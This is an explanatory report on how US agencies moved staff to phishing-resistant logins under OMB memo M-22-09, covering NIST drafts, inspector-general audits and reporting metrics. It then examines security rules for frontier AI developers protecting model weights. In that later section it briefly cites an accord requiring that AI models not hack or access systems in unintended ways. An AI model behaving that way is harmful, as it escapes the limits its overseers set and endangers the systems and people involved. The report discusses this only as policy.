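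FIPS 201-3 left the details to a revision of SP 800-157, NIST's guidelines on derived credentials. NIST published the first draft in January 2023 and the final public draft, *Guidelines for Derived Personal Identity Verification (PIV) Credentials* (Ferraiolo, Regenscheid and Fenton, 2024), on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after OMB's deadline. It took comments until 10 January 2025. In August 2026 NIST still presented the document as a final public draft.

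The credential options changed somewhat over time. When NIST completed FIPS 201-3, an article in McMorrow Reports quoting NIST's Hildegard Ferraiolo listed both FIDO devices and one-time passwords as examples of the new options. That same week, M-22-09 ruled out one-time passwords for staff. By the 2024 draft, the certificate-free credentials NIST was adding were phishing-resistant, according to Biometric Update's *NIST releases final public drafts of PIV credential guidelines*.

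Without certificates, an employee can't use her FIDO2 key to log in directly to another agency's systems, because only the agency where she registered the key has the matching public key. Ferraiolo and colleagues therefore rely on federation, in which the employee logs in to her own agency and that agency confirms her identity to the other one. NIST drafted a companion document, SP 800-217, to explain how to do this.

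Agencies could still use FIDO during the slow revision, as USDA did. But an agency that wanted its security keys to count as PIV credentials had to work from a draft throughout M-22-09's compliance period and for almost two years afterwards.

### Interior's password-only systems

By 2022 most Interior Department systems used the department's central MFA service, but some still relied on passwords for reasons the department described as budgetary, technical and operational. On 26 August 2022, acting chief information officer Hartley wrote in *Implementation of Multi-Factor Authentication using Phishing-Resistant Credentials Directive* that Interior could no longer accept the risk.

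Hartley ordered all bureaus and offices to enforce MFA on every information system through one of the department's approved phishing-resistant services. By the end of fiscal 2024, which was also OMB's deadline, they had to modernise or replace any system that couldn't work with those services. A bureau that expected to miss the deadline had to write a plan with milestones and costs, and complete that plan by the end of fiscal 2025.

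The written plan gave Interior a record of delays, which M-22-09 did not require, but it also gave bureaus a second deadline one year after OMB's. Hartley told her own office to identify anything that might prevent 100% adoption of phishing-resistant MFA by the end of fiscal 2025, so in 2022 Interior was already preparing to finish after OMB's deadline. The directive provided no money and instructed the bureaus' technology chiefs to work with their directors to win support for replacing old systems.

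In January 2023 the Department of the Interior's independent Office of Inspector General (OIG) published an inspection in which it had tried to crack the department's passwords. Login systems store a hash of each password, and an attacker who copies the hashes can test guesses on his own computers until one produces a match. Limits on failed logins don't slow him down, because he doesn't contact the login page until he has the right password.

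The inspectors concluded that the Interior Department's management practices and password complexity rules were not enough to prevent unauthorised access to its systems and data. The title of their report mentions easily cracked passwords and a lack of multi-factor authentication. Complexity rules offer little protection because a password such as "Summer2022!" has a capital letter, digits and a symbol but is still easy to guess. OMB had already told agencies to drop these rules.

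Two of the inspectors' recommendations were still open in December 2025, almost three years later. One was to prioritize monitoring and protecting accounts that belonged to senior officials or had elevated privileges, and the other was to make sure that staff disabled inactive accounts promptly. Both would limit what a thief could do with a cracked password, though neither involves adding MFA. The owner of an abandoned account, for example, is unlikely to notice that someone else has logged in.

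A later audit suggests that Interior's identity controls remained incomplete in the last year that Hartley had allowed. The accounting firm KPMG examined six of the department's bureaus and offices for fiscal 2025 and said that identity and access management, among other areas, needed improvement. It also recommended a process to hold bureaus accountable for the weaknesses it found, according to the Department of the Interior OIG's *Independent Auditors’ Performance Audit Report*. The inspector general published only a summary, to avoid helping attackers, and the summary doesn't show whether any systems still accepted passwords alone.

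### Why phishable logins remained

Old applications were still an obstacle after the deadline. USDA's approach works only for applications that can accept a login from a central service, and large departments may not know which of their applications can't. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) examined 24 applications and support systems. It found that VA applied its security programme inconsistently, and listed identity management and access controls among seven areas with weaknesses.

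The auditors also found that VA's independent assessment group could examine only a small portion of the systems due for review each year, and that people who supported the systems carried out other assessments. These findings cover security controls in general, but these limits also make it harder to catch an application that still accepts a password. VA rejected all 19 recommendations, saying that many of the actions were already under way or complete, or did not reflect the current state of its programme.

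The problem was clearer at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* (2026) rated identity and access management "Defined", or level 2 of 5, as of July 2025. Auditors count level 4 as effective. Level 2 means HHS had written policies but did not follow them consistently. Two of the three questions behind the rating concern phishing-resistant logins, for ordinary and privileged users, and the third concerns how the agency manages privileged accounts. The rating doesn't show how many HHS staff could still use a phishable login, but it makes full compliance ten months after the deadline very unlikely.

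M-22-09 also covers contractors and partners, which adds the difficulty of changing systems that the agency doesn't run. Hartley applied Interior's directive to systems hosted elsewhere and to systems funded by states, local governments, grants or other agencies. Interior may need a contractor's cooperation to change such a system, and a state employee who uses it probably has no PIV card. At VA, auditors closed some earlier recommendations in 2025 after the department improved its security monitoring of contractor-run systems, so this part of the work was still under way well after M-22-09 was issued.

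Operational equipment, such as the controls for a building or a pump, may not have a browser or a port for a security key. Several operators may also share one account, so the login doesn't identify who is using it. Connected sensors often communicate without anyone present to touch a key. In May 2024, less than five months before the deadline, OMB was still exploring phishing-resistant options for applications, operational technology and connected devices, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *OMB explores addressing MFA needs for applications, operational technology in federal agencies* (2024).

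Exemptions can spread well beyond unusual cases. The accounting firm Williams Adley audited the Education Department for the year to June 2025 and found that all 48 new users it sampled had exemptions from PIV (Department of Education OIG, *The U.S. Department of Education’s Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014*, 2025). The department had no department-wide rules for granting exemptions and kept issuing equipment set up for an alternative to PIV. Earlier audits had found the same three problems.

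Exempting a user from the card doesn't necessarily violate M-22-09, because the user could log in with a security key instead. But the auditors cited these exemptions in concluding that Education had not put strong authentication in place for ordinary users on every system they examined. They rated the department's logins at level 3 for ordinary users and level 4 for privileged users. Education's overall programme still qualified as effective because nine of its ten areas reached level 4. The exception was identity and access management, so an agency's overall security rating can hide a weakness in its logins.

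The sample covered only new users, who are the most likely to be waiting for a card, so it can't show how common exemptions were across the department. It does show the risk in routinely exempting new employees, who may keep the weaker login unless someone reviews the exemption when the card arrives.

The same issue arises in account recovery later in an employee's career. USDA found that many employees at some point needed access without a physical card, and it used to give them a waiver and a password. Giving employees a second phishing-resistant credential in advance, such as a security key, is safer. An employee who leaves her card at home can use the key, and the help desk doesn't need to create a password that an attacker could phish.

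Agencies must also remove each extra credential when an employee leaves or loses it. Williams Adley checked six people who had left the Education Department and found that one kept privileged network access for four days, because staff had not properly followed the departure procedures. USDA's link to its human resources system reduces this risk by removing credentials automatically, as long as someone records the departure on time.

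## How far agencies met the deadlines, 2021 to 2026

HHS, Education and VA had weaknesses in their login controls after the deadline of 30 September 2024, but three departments are too few to judge the whole government by. M-22-09 didn't require regular reports on phishing-resistant logins, so most government-wide figures come from the security reports agencies file under FISMA. OMB asks about phishing-resistant logins in those reports, but the figures officials have published mostly measure other things.

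### What agencies count

Each year, OMB and CISA give agencies' chief information officers (CIOs) a list of security questions called the CIO metrics. OMB's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024) is the list for the fiscal year that began the day after the deadline. For logins, agencies report the number of information systems, not users or accounts. A system may be one application or several that an agency secures together.

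Agencies report the systems they run separately from those contractors run for them, and sort both by how much harm a breach would do. For logins by staff, contractors and partners, each system can belong to only one of three groups.

| Group | What the system allows | Meets the 2021 order's MFA rule | Meets M-22-09's rule for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant | Only a phishing-resistant login, such as PIV or FIDO2 | Yes | Yes |
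| Phishable MFA | Codes by text, voice or app, or push approvals | Yes | No |
| Single factor | A password alone, even if MFA is available as an option | No | No |

The difference between the last two columns can be large. Suppose an agency has 100 systems, of which 60 require a phishing-resistant login, 35 accept codes or push approvals, and 5 accept a password alone. The agency can truthfully report that 95% of its systems have MFA, although only 60% comply with M-22-09.

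Under OMB's fairly strict counting rules, an agency may count a system as having MFA only if every application in it does. As in M-22-09, OMB considers the login to the application, so a payroll program that accepts a password counts as single-factor even if staff need a card to reach the network. OMB asks separately how many systems are set up this way.

Counting systems still gives a payroll system with 100,000 users the same weight as a room-booking system with 50, so an agency could report 95% while most of its staff used a phishable login every day. Single sign-on can also make the percentage jump. USDA's central login service handles more than 600 applications, so one change to it could alter the status of many systems at once.

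An agency with thousands of short exceptions could look the same in these numbers as one with none, because OMB tells agencies that temporary exceptions for individual users are not a reason to list a system as single-factor. If a help desk lets an employee who has lost her card use a password for a week, the system can stay out of the single-factor group. This rule is reasonable, since almost every large system has an exception on any given day.

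Agencies also answer the login questions themselves, while CISA's monitoring tools fill in some other answers automatically, such as the average number of laptops and servers that they detect on an agency's network. For a system with a weaker login, an agency can report compensating controls, which are other protections that reduce the risk. OMB accepts these controls only if the agency has assessed them and documented that they are effective, and it asks how many an auditor or assessor has checked in the past year.

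OMB treats systems that contain connected sensors or operational equipment, such as building controls, as a separate group. An agency has to know which of these devices it has before it can report fully on logins for the group. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), only three of 22 large civilian agencies had an initial inventory of these devices by December 2024, and 15 had one by September 2026. Agencies' answers about these logins were therefore probably incomplete around the time of the deadline.

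Another question covers software that the government considers critical. Agencies report how many of these products have phishing-resistant MFA for all users and administrators. They can instead report that they have accepted the risk of going without it.

For public websites, agencies report how many systems offer a phishing-resistant option, how many offer only weaker MFA, and how many offer only a password. The last group matters because M-22-09's rule for public systems doesn't cover password-only websites.

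Large agencies that miss OMB's MFA targets must also give details of each system that falls short. OMB should therefore have a list of late systems, even though M-22-09 didn't ask for one.

### How inspectors general rate agencies

Each agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor, also evaluates its security every year, using a separate set of questions. *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) contains the questions, which OMB developed with the inspectors general's council. Auditors rate the maturity of an agency's practices rather than counting systems. They use the same five-level scale as HHS's auditors, in which level 4 normally counts as effective.

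The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Housing Finance Agency’s Information Security Programs and Practices* (2026) rated the housing regulator's security at level 2 overall. That single rating covers 25 questions auditors had to answer across ten areas, including identity and access management. Auditors could also use their judgement to call a programme effective at a level below 4.

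These ratings are independent, since an inspector general can test a system that a CIO has reported as compliant, but they are coarse. Auditors may give two agencies the same level 3 rating, for consistent implementation, even if one has many more phishable systems. Questions about logins also make up only a small part of the total.

Agencies and inspectors general told GAO in an earlier review that some FISMA metrics did not always evaluate security programmes accurately. They wanted OMB to tie the metrics to clear performance goals and account for risk, staffing problems and agency size. Adjusting for risk would help with logins in particular, since a phishable login to a background-investigation database matters much more than one to a room-booking system.

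### The published figures

The first public count came in May 2022, six months after the executive order's MFA deadline. The federal chief information security officer, Chris DeRusha, and CISA's Eric Goldstein told a House subcommittee that agencies had made progress on MFA and encryption. Members replied that only 13 agencies "out of dozens" had fully deployed MFA, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

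That count was pass or fail, so an agency with MFA on 98% of its systems would have failed along with one that had barely started. It also included any kind of MFA, so some of the 13 agencies may have relied on phishable codes.

OMB then began publishing scores out of 100. In OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* for fiscal 2023, 12 agencies scored above 90, up from one the year before. OMB gave points for answers to the CIO metrics, with up to 40 for protective measures, including MFA, encryption and fixing software flaws, and up to 15 for each of four other areas, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them.

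The rise suggests that large agencies improved quickly on the things OMB was measuring, but the total is a poor measure of login security. It also covers practices such as disaster recovery plans and programs that let outside researchers report security flaws, so an agency could lose several points for phishable logins and still score above 90. In the same report, OMB described agencies' progress in deploying MFA at the application layer simply as "notable".

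In September 2024, the month of the deadline, federal CIO Clare Martorana gave the most optimistic assessment, saying the 24 large agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range" on the zero trust strategy's initial goals, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades* (2024). Across the whole government, the completion rate had risen from 81% to 87%.

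If the 87% is an average that includes the large agencies, smaller agencies must have averaged less. That would make sense, because a small agency needs many of the same security tools as a department but has fewer specialists to install them. Martorana's statement doesn't include how she weighted the agencies, though, or which goals were still incomplete.

Three months later, the federal CIO's office published a figure that looks much worse. In OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024), 52% of large agencies had achieved more than 90% of the milestones in Executive Order 14028. The two figures must cover different tasks, because Martorana had put every agency in the high 90s in September. Martorana was describing progress on the strategy's initial goals, while the December figure tracks the executive order.

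The 52% probably comes from OMB's scores, which cover 23 agencies, apparently the 24 large ones without the Defense Department. Twelve out of 23 is 52%, and no whole number out of 24 gives that percentage. OMB also described the scores as progress towards the executive order's milestones. In five successive editions of the scores, the number of agencies at 90 or above was 1, 2, 12, 12 and 16. The 52% matches the two editions with 12, so it may repeat the count from the fiscal 2023 report as a percentage. In the last edition of Biden's term, the other seven agencies all scored in the 80s.

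The latest figures are from September 2026, when Greg Bird, a deputy associate director at CISA, said that 90% of large agencies had begun implementing zero trust and that adoption elsewhere in the government was about 87%, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Martorana's 87% was a different measure, since she was describing how much of the work was complete across the whole government.

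| Date | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 13 agencies had fully deployed MFA | Agencies with MFA of any kind throughout |
| Fiscal 2023 | 12 agencies scored above 90 out of 100 | Points across the whole security programme |
| September 2024 | Large agencies in the "high 90 percent range"; 87% across the government | Completion of the zero trust strategy's initial goals |
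| December 2024 | 52% of large agencies had met over 90% of milestones | Agencies past a threshold on the 2021 executive order |
| September 2026 | 90% of large agencies; about 87% elsewhere | Agencies that had begun zero trust; adoption in the rest of the government |

These numbers can't be read as a trend because some count agencies, others measure how much of a task is complete, and the task changes from row to row. None is a percentage of systems, users or accounts with phishing-resistant logins.

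### The missing figure for phishing-resistant logins

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States*, published in May 2024, stated that the "vast majority" of agencies had made progress on deploying phishing-resistant MFA, according to Federal News Network. The same article reports that intrusion-monitoring software covered 92% of federal devices, but it gives no comparable figure for logins.

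An agency "made progress" whether it moved from 10% of its systems to 12% or from 80% to 100%. An agency that had finished before the period began might not count at all.

OMB could work out a better figure from the answers it already collects:

phishing-resistant share = systems that require phishing-resistant login ÷ all systems

It could publish this separately for the most sensitive systems, since agencies already sort their answers by impact level. The denominator would need care because it includes systems with no user logins, but even a rough share would show more about compliance with M-22-09 than a score out of 100.

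Without that figure, the best evidence comes from individual agencies, and it shows that compliance was incomplete well after the deadline. HHS's auditors found in 2025 that the department did not consistently follow its own identity policies. In July 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs those health programmes, was still setting login requirements. CMS's *CISO Memo 26-05* (2026) gives staff instructions for logging in with PIV and other phishing-resistant methods, and sets out a process for system owners who need the agency to accept the risk of not meeting the requirements.

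These cases show that the government had not fully complied by September 2024. We can't tell from them whether it was at 60% or 95%, because auditors write about the weaknesses they find and rarely publish system counts. Given the scores and the number of people who already had PIV cards, a reader could reasonably believe that most large agencies had moved most of their staff to phishing-resistant logins, but the public figures can't confirm it.

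An agency can also require a strong login without showing that the requirement works. In October 2024 CISA's zero trust lead, Brandy Sanchez, wanted agencies to describe how they were testing their defences, including whether they used testers who try to break in. Two years later Bird told agencies to stop showing that security controls exist and "start proving that they actually work". A tester could try to sign in to each application with a password or a text-message code, including through its recovery page. The number of successful attempts would be harder to dispute than an agency's own report.

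### GAO's review of zero trust plans

GAO published its own government-wide assessment, *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance*, on 18 November 2026. It compared the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies with selected OMB and NIST guidance. The group is the 24 large agencies without the Defense Department and, presumably, the Agency for International Development, which the administration closed in 2025.

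As of August 2026, five agencies had fully addressed the guidance and 17 had not, according to *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026). The five were the Departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration, and the Social Security Administration. The headline overstates the finding, because GAO judged agencies' written plans and did not test whether their systems had adopted zero trust or whether anyone could still log in with a text-message code.

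Bracken reports that 20 of the 22 agencies had fully developed plans and that NASA's was partly complete. HHS had decided not to write a central plan. Its officials said they were instead tracking progress across its many component agencies, using a CISA scale that rates how far an agency has moved towards zero trust.

One of the most common gaps was in documenting how agencies' most valuable and most sensitive systems rated on CISA's scale, which OMB had told them to do. Thirteen agencies had done this fully, six in part and three not at all. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was among those that had not fully done it. Identity is one of the pillars of zero trust, so an agency that hasn't rated a critical system may not know how secure that system's logins are.

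GAO also found that several agencies, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, had not fully identified the "actors" (people and automated accounts) that use their systems. An agency can't move an account to a phishing-resistant login if it doesn't know the account exists, as can happen with an old service account whose password never changes.

GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies. HHS received six and Commerce four, while Education, Energy and Homeland Security received one each. Thirteen agencies agreed with their recommendations. The other four, Agriculture, Interior, the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials gave several reasons for the gaps, including limited staff and money.

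The quality of an agency's plan is a weak predictor of how secure its logins are. VA was among the five agencies whose plans passed, yet its inspector general's audit for fiscal 2025 found weaknesses in identity management and access controls. Agriculture's plan failed on two points, but the department had given FIDO credentials to about 40,000 users. Plan and logins were both weak at HHS, which had no central plan and a low rating for its logins.

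Poor planning is still a problem for the remaining work. GAO warned that managers without complete information may not be able to direct money and staff where they are needed. Agencies have usually left their oldest and most difficult applications until last, and a good plan would help most with budget requests for those applications.

### Policy after the deadline

In the summer before the deadline, the White House asked agencies to update their zero trust plans. The updates were due to OMB and the Office of the National Cyber Director by 7 November 2024 and were to pay particular attention to agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems. Sanchez said the aim was to bring some accountability, but "not to grade agencies", according to Federal News Network.

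In January 2025, OMB restated the policy in *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (M-25-04; Young, 2025). The memo called M-22-09 the Federal Zero Trust Strategy and required agencies to keep raising the maturity of their zero trust defences. It also asked a group of agency security officials to keep looking for ways to record how much agencies relied on authorised exceptions and waivers. Such a record would help fill one of the largest gaps in the login data.

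President Biden signed Executive Order 14144 the next day, 16 January 2025. It told civilian agencies to start using commercial phishing-resistant standards such as WebAuthn, in pilots or more widely. In June 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14306 deleted that instruction but left the 2021 order in place.

After the deletion, M-22-09 still required agencies to stop accepting phishable logins from staff, and the login guidelines that NIST published the following month required the same groups to use phishing-resistant methods. But agencies no longer had a presidential instruction to try alternatives to the PIV card. This matters most for workers who can't get a card, such as USDA's seasonal staff.

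OMB and the Department of Homeland Security did not issue the yearly FISMA instructions for fiscal 2026, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General. On 17 March 2026, OMB and the inspectors general's council told auditors to reuse the 2025 questions, and FHFA's auditors also relied on M-25-04. OMB had still not issued the guidance when ExecutiveGov covered a separate GAO review in October, after the fiscal year had ended.

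Using the same questions for two years makes the audit results easier to compare. But OMB also uses the yearly guidance to set reporting duties and dates, so letting it lapse removed a regular occasion to press late agencies. CISA was less able to help them, too. Bird acknowledged that many staff had left in recent years and that this had affected CISA's support for other agencies, though he said staffing was beginning to recover.

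M-22-09 appears to still be in force. Young's 2025 guidance treats it as current policy, and auditors were still applying that guidance in 2026. In November 2026, Bird credited M-22-09 with much of the government's progress on zero trust, according to MeriTalk. An OMB memorandum does not expire when a deadline in it passes, so agencies still have to keep phishable methods out of routine staff logins. But the only deadline for finishing the work passed more than two years ago.

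Bird's advice also put less weight on logins than the 2022 strategy did. He urged agencies to first find out what is on their networks rather than automatically start with identity controls, and he warned that extra login steps can frustrate employees. This advice suits an agency that has already moved its staff to strong logins, and is consistent with GAO's finding about unidentified accounts. But an agency with many phishable systems could use it to justify delaying their replacement or upgrade.

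In August 2026 OMB issued M-26-18, a memorandum on Login.gov, the shared service that the public uses to sign in to federal websites. M-22-09 still sets the rule for staff. M-26-18 requires agency heads to certify missed deadlines, whereas under M-22-09 a late agency only had to answer OMB's questions. The certification is a modest penalty, but it makes the delay the responsibility of the person who can move money and staff to fix it. The CIO, who reports the late systems under FISMA, often lacks the authority to do that.

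## Security rules for frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

OMB can order an agency to stop accepting text-message codes, but it has no such power over the servers where a private company keeps its model weights. Frontier AI developers work under voluntary commitments, a European code of practice and new state laws. Most of these call for protecting model weights but let developers choose the login method. The European code mentions MFA, but not the phishing-resistant kind. The most specific recommendation for security keys comes from RAND, a research organisation with no authority over developers.

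### The 2023 commitments and the value of weights

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased model weights. It did not specify a login method.

RAND (2024) explained why thieves might want a model's weights. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who copies the weights pays only to run the model, and RAND put that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief also avoids the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers.

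RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and the French company Mistral's model leaked through a customer with early access, so better staff logins would probably not have prevented either leak.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It defined five security levels according to which attackers a system should be able to stop and listed minimum measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

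| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules it adds on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | MFA for accounts with sensitive access, usually a password plus a code by text or from an app |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | FIDO login or a hardware security key to reach the weights |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
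| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Secure hardware for access, and weights stored in isolation |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

A developer can reach SL1 with text or app codes, which M-22-09 forbids for federal staff.

SL2 requires a security key for what RAND calls sensitive interactions, which include reading the weights directly, using code that can reach them, and changing any code or settings that affect the system's security. An employee must use her key for each such action unless she has already used it within a short time, such as the past 60 seconds. NIST's strictest level allows 12-hour sessions. Under RAND's rule, a thief who copied her session cookie would have about a minute to use it, although malicious software on her laptop could still wait for her to touch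 the key.

RAND's rule requires staff to log in more often than M-22-09 does, but it covers fewer systems. M-22-09 applies to routine staff logins across an agency. Under SL2, an employee who needs her key to open the weights might still log in to her email with a text code, and an intruder who got into her email could look for a way into other systems.

SL3 largely closes this gap by requiring the "Advanced" stage of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, the same scale that agencies were supposed to apply to their most valuable systems. At that stage, an organisation begins to use phishing-resistant MFA for all its users.

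Following RAND's advice exactly would give a developer better keys than many agencies have, but a worse password policy. RAND's examples of good practice include mixed capital letters and numbers, and a new password every several months. In M-22-09, OMB told agencies to drop such rules.

SL2 doesn't try to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 does, so it limits what people can do after they log in. In one arrangement that RAND suggests, researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but each can take out only 1 GB of data a month. For a model whose weights fill 1 TB, one researcher would need

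1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per month = 1,000 months,

or about 83 years, to remove the whole model. An attacker who had phished one account would face the same limit.

RAND suggests capping the number of such accounts, for example at 50. Someone using all 50 could copy out the weights in 20 months. RAND also warns that a model still works fairly well when compressed to 4 bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits, the compressed copy takes up 250 GB and could be copied out through the 50 accounts in five months. That rate is far above RAND's example of a safe total, which is under 1% of the weights a year. A developer that set quotas this high would still depend heavily on strong logins and on noticing unusual downloads.

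The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, so security keys are among the least disputed parts of the scheme. The experts disagreed more at each higher level. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

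RAND presented the levels as information for security teams, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to techniques for improving models, listing 44 ways to steal them and proposing five further levels. Logins protect this knowledge less well, since an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

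### The European code of practice

The European Union has the most detailed security text with legal weight. The European Commission released its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

The security measures are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting had 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

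The chapter requires MFA as one of several general measures to keep intruders off the company's network, along with strong passwords, zero trust and limits on sharing accounts. It also requires the developer to explicitly authorise each person and program that can access unreleased weights, enforce this through MFA, and check the authorisations at least every six months.

Neither passage specifies phishing-resistant MFA, so a developer whose staff log in with six-digit codes could claim to comply. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules, could argue that developers will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", as the chapter recognises, and that NIST and CISA both treat phishing-resistant login as the stronger option. But the developer could reply that the drafters chose the general term more than three years after OMB had used the specific one.

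The chapter's measure against social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker) is to filter email for phishing attempts. An email filter would have missed the text messages that lured Twilio and Cloudflare employees to fake login pages in 2022.

The rules on outside checks are also loose. Developers that sign the code must obtain regular independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and they are the first to judge whether it is. They must also run frequent tests, "as appropriate" to the risk, in which a team plays the attacker. Such a test would quickly find a login that accepts a relayed one-time code, if the team tried relaying one.

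The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The framework must cover the developer's cybersecurity practices for preventing outsiders and insiders from changing or transferring unreleased model weights (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers must update it at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

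*California SB 53* (2025) doesn't tell a developer which login method to use. Its purpose, according to the California Legislature's findings, is to create more transparency. But a developer must also follow the framework it publishes, so if a company wrote "all staff use security keys," the state could enforce that commitment. A company that wrote only "we use strong access controls" would comply more easily but tell the public much less.

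Developers may also redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). This is reasonable for details such as network layouts, but these are poor reasons to hide whether staff use security keys, because knowing this doesn't help an attacker get past them. Google and Cloudflare both announced that they required keys.

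The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set a broader duty. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, preferred this to California's approach because it would give the public recourse against a company that failed to protect them. A duty to be "reasonable" could come to include phishing-resistant login as it becomes normal practice, but somebody would have to establish that after the fact.

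New York later revised the act. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

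- internal controls on its models
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

The commitments quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) require controls that monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The quoted commitments concern the models' own behaviour and don't mention staff logins or the theft of weights.

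The auditor assesses whether these controls work as intended, and may test a company's login system if the company counts it among them. Otherwise, the company can pass the audit while its engineers still log in with codes sent by text message. The results go to the company's board, which has no duty under the accord to publish them.

The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Those meetings could produce a shared standard on logins.

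| | Who it covers | Security duty | Who checks | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Protect unreleased weights, with MFA of any kind | AI Office; outside reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate | AI Act duties from August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | State attorney general, who can seek penalties | January 2026 |
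| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Cybersecurity protections, in the bill passed in 2025 | The state; developers register from November 2026 | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Controls on models' capabilities and behaviour | Outside auditor, reporting to the company's board | September 2026, voluntary |

### Federal standards still in preparation

Federal agencies have already recommended phishing-resistant MFA around AI systems, but their advice is not binding. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the National Security Agency published in 2024 with CISA and allied governments, advises organisations to "ensure the use of phishing-resistant multifactor authentication" for access to information and services, and to encrypt weights in storage. The advice is mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, such as a bank that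 installs a model on its own servers. A company training a new model would have to apply it by analogy.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 may lead to something closer to a standard for developers. It directs agencies to quickly develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also sets up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

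The administration had not published the framework for that process by 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released a coalition letter urging President Trump to do so. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether it covers how developers' staff log in. A company preparing to comply, or a competitor deciding whether to join, needs to know what the government expects.

On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

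### What developers say about their own logins

Google has the longest public record on security keys of any company mentioned here. But the results it reported in 2018 predate the Gemini models and cover work accounts in general, so they don't show what an engineer must do today to access the model weights.

Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025 to recommend protections for model weights roughly in line with RAND's security levels, starting at SL2 for models with certain dangerous capabilities. SL2 includes security keys for access to weights, but "roughly in line" allows a developer to meet the goal of a level without adopting every measure on RAND's list.

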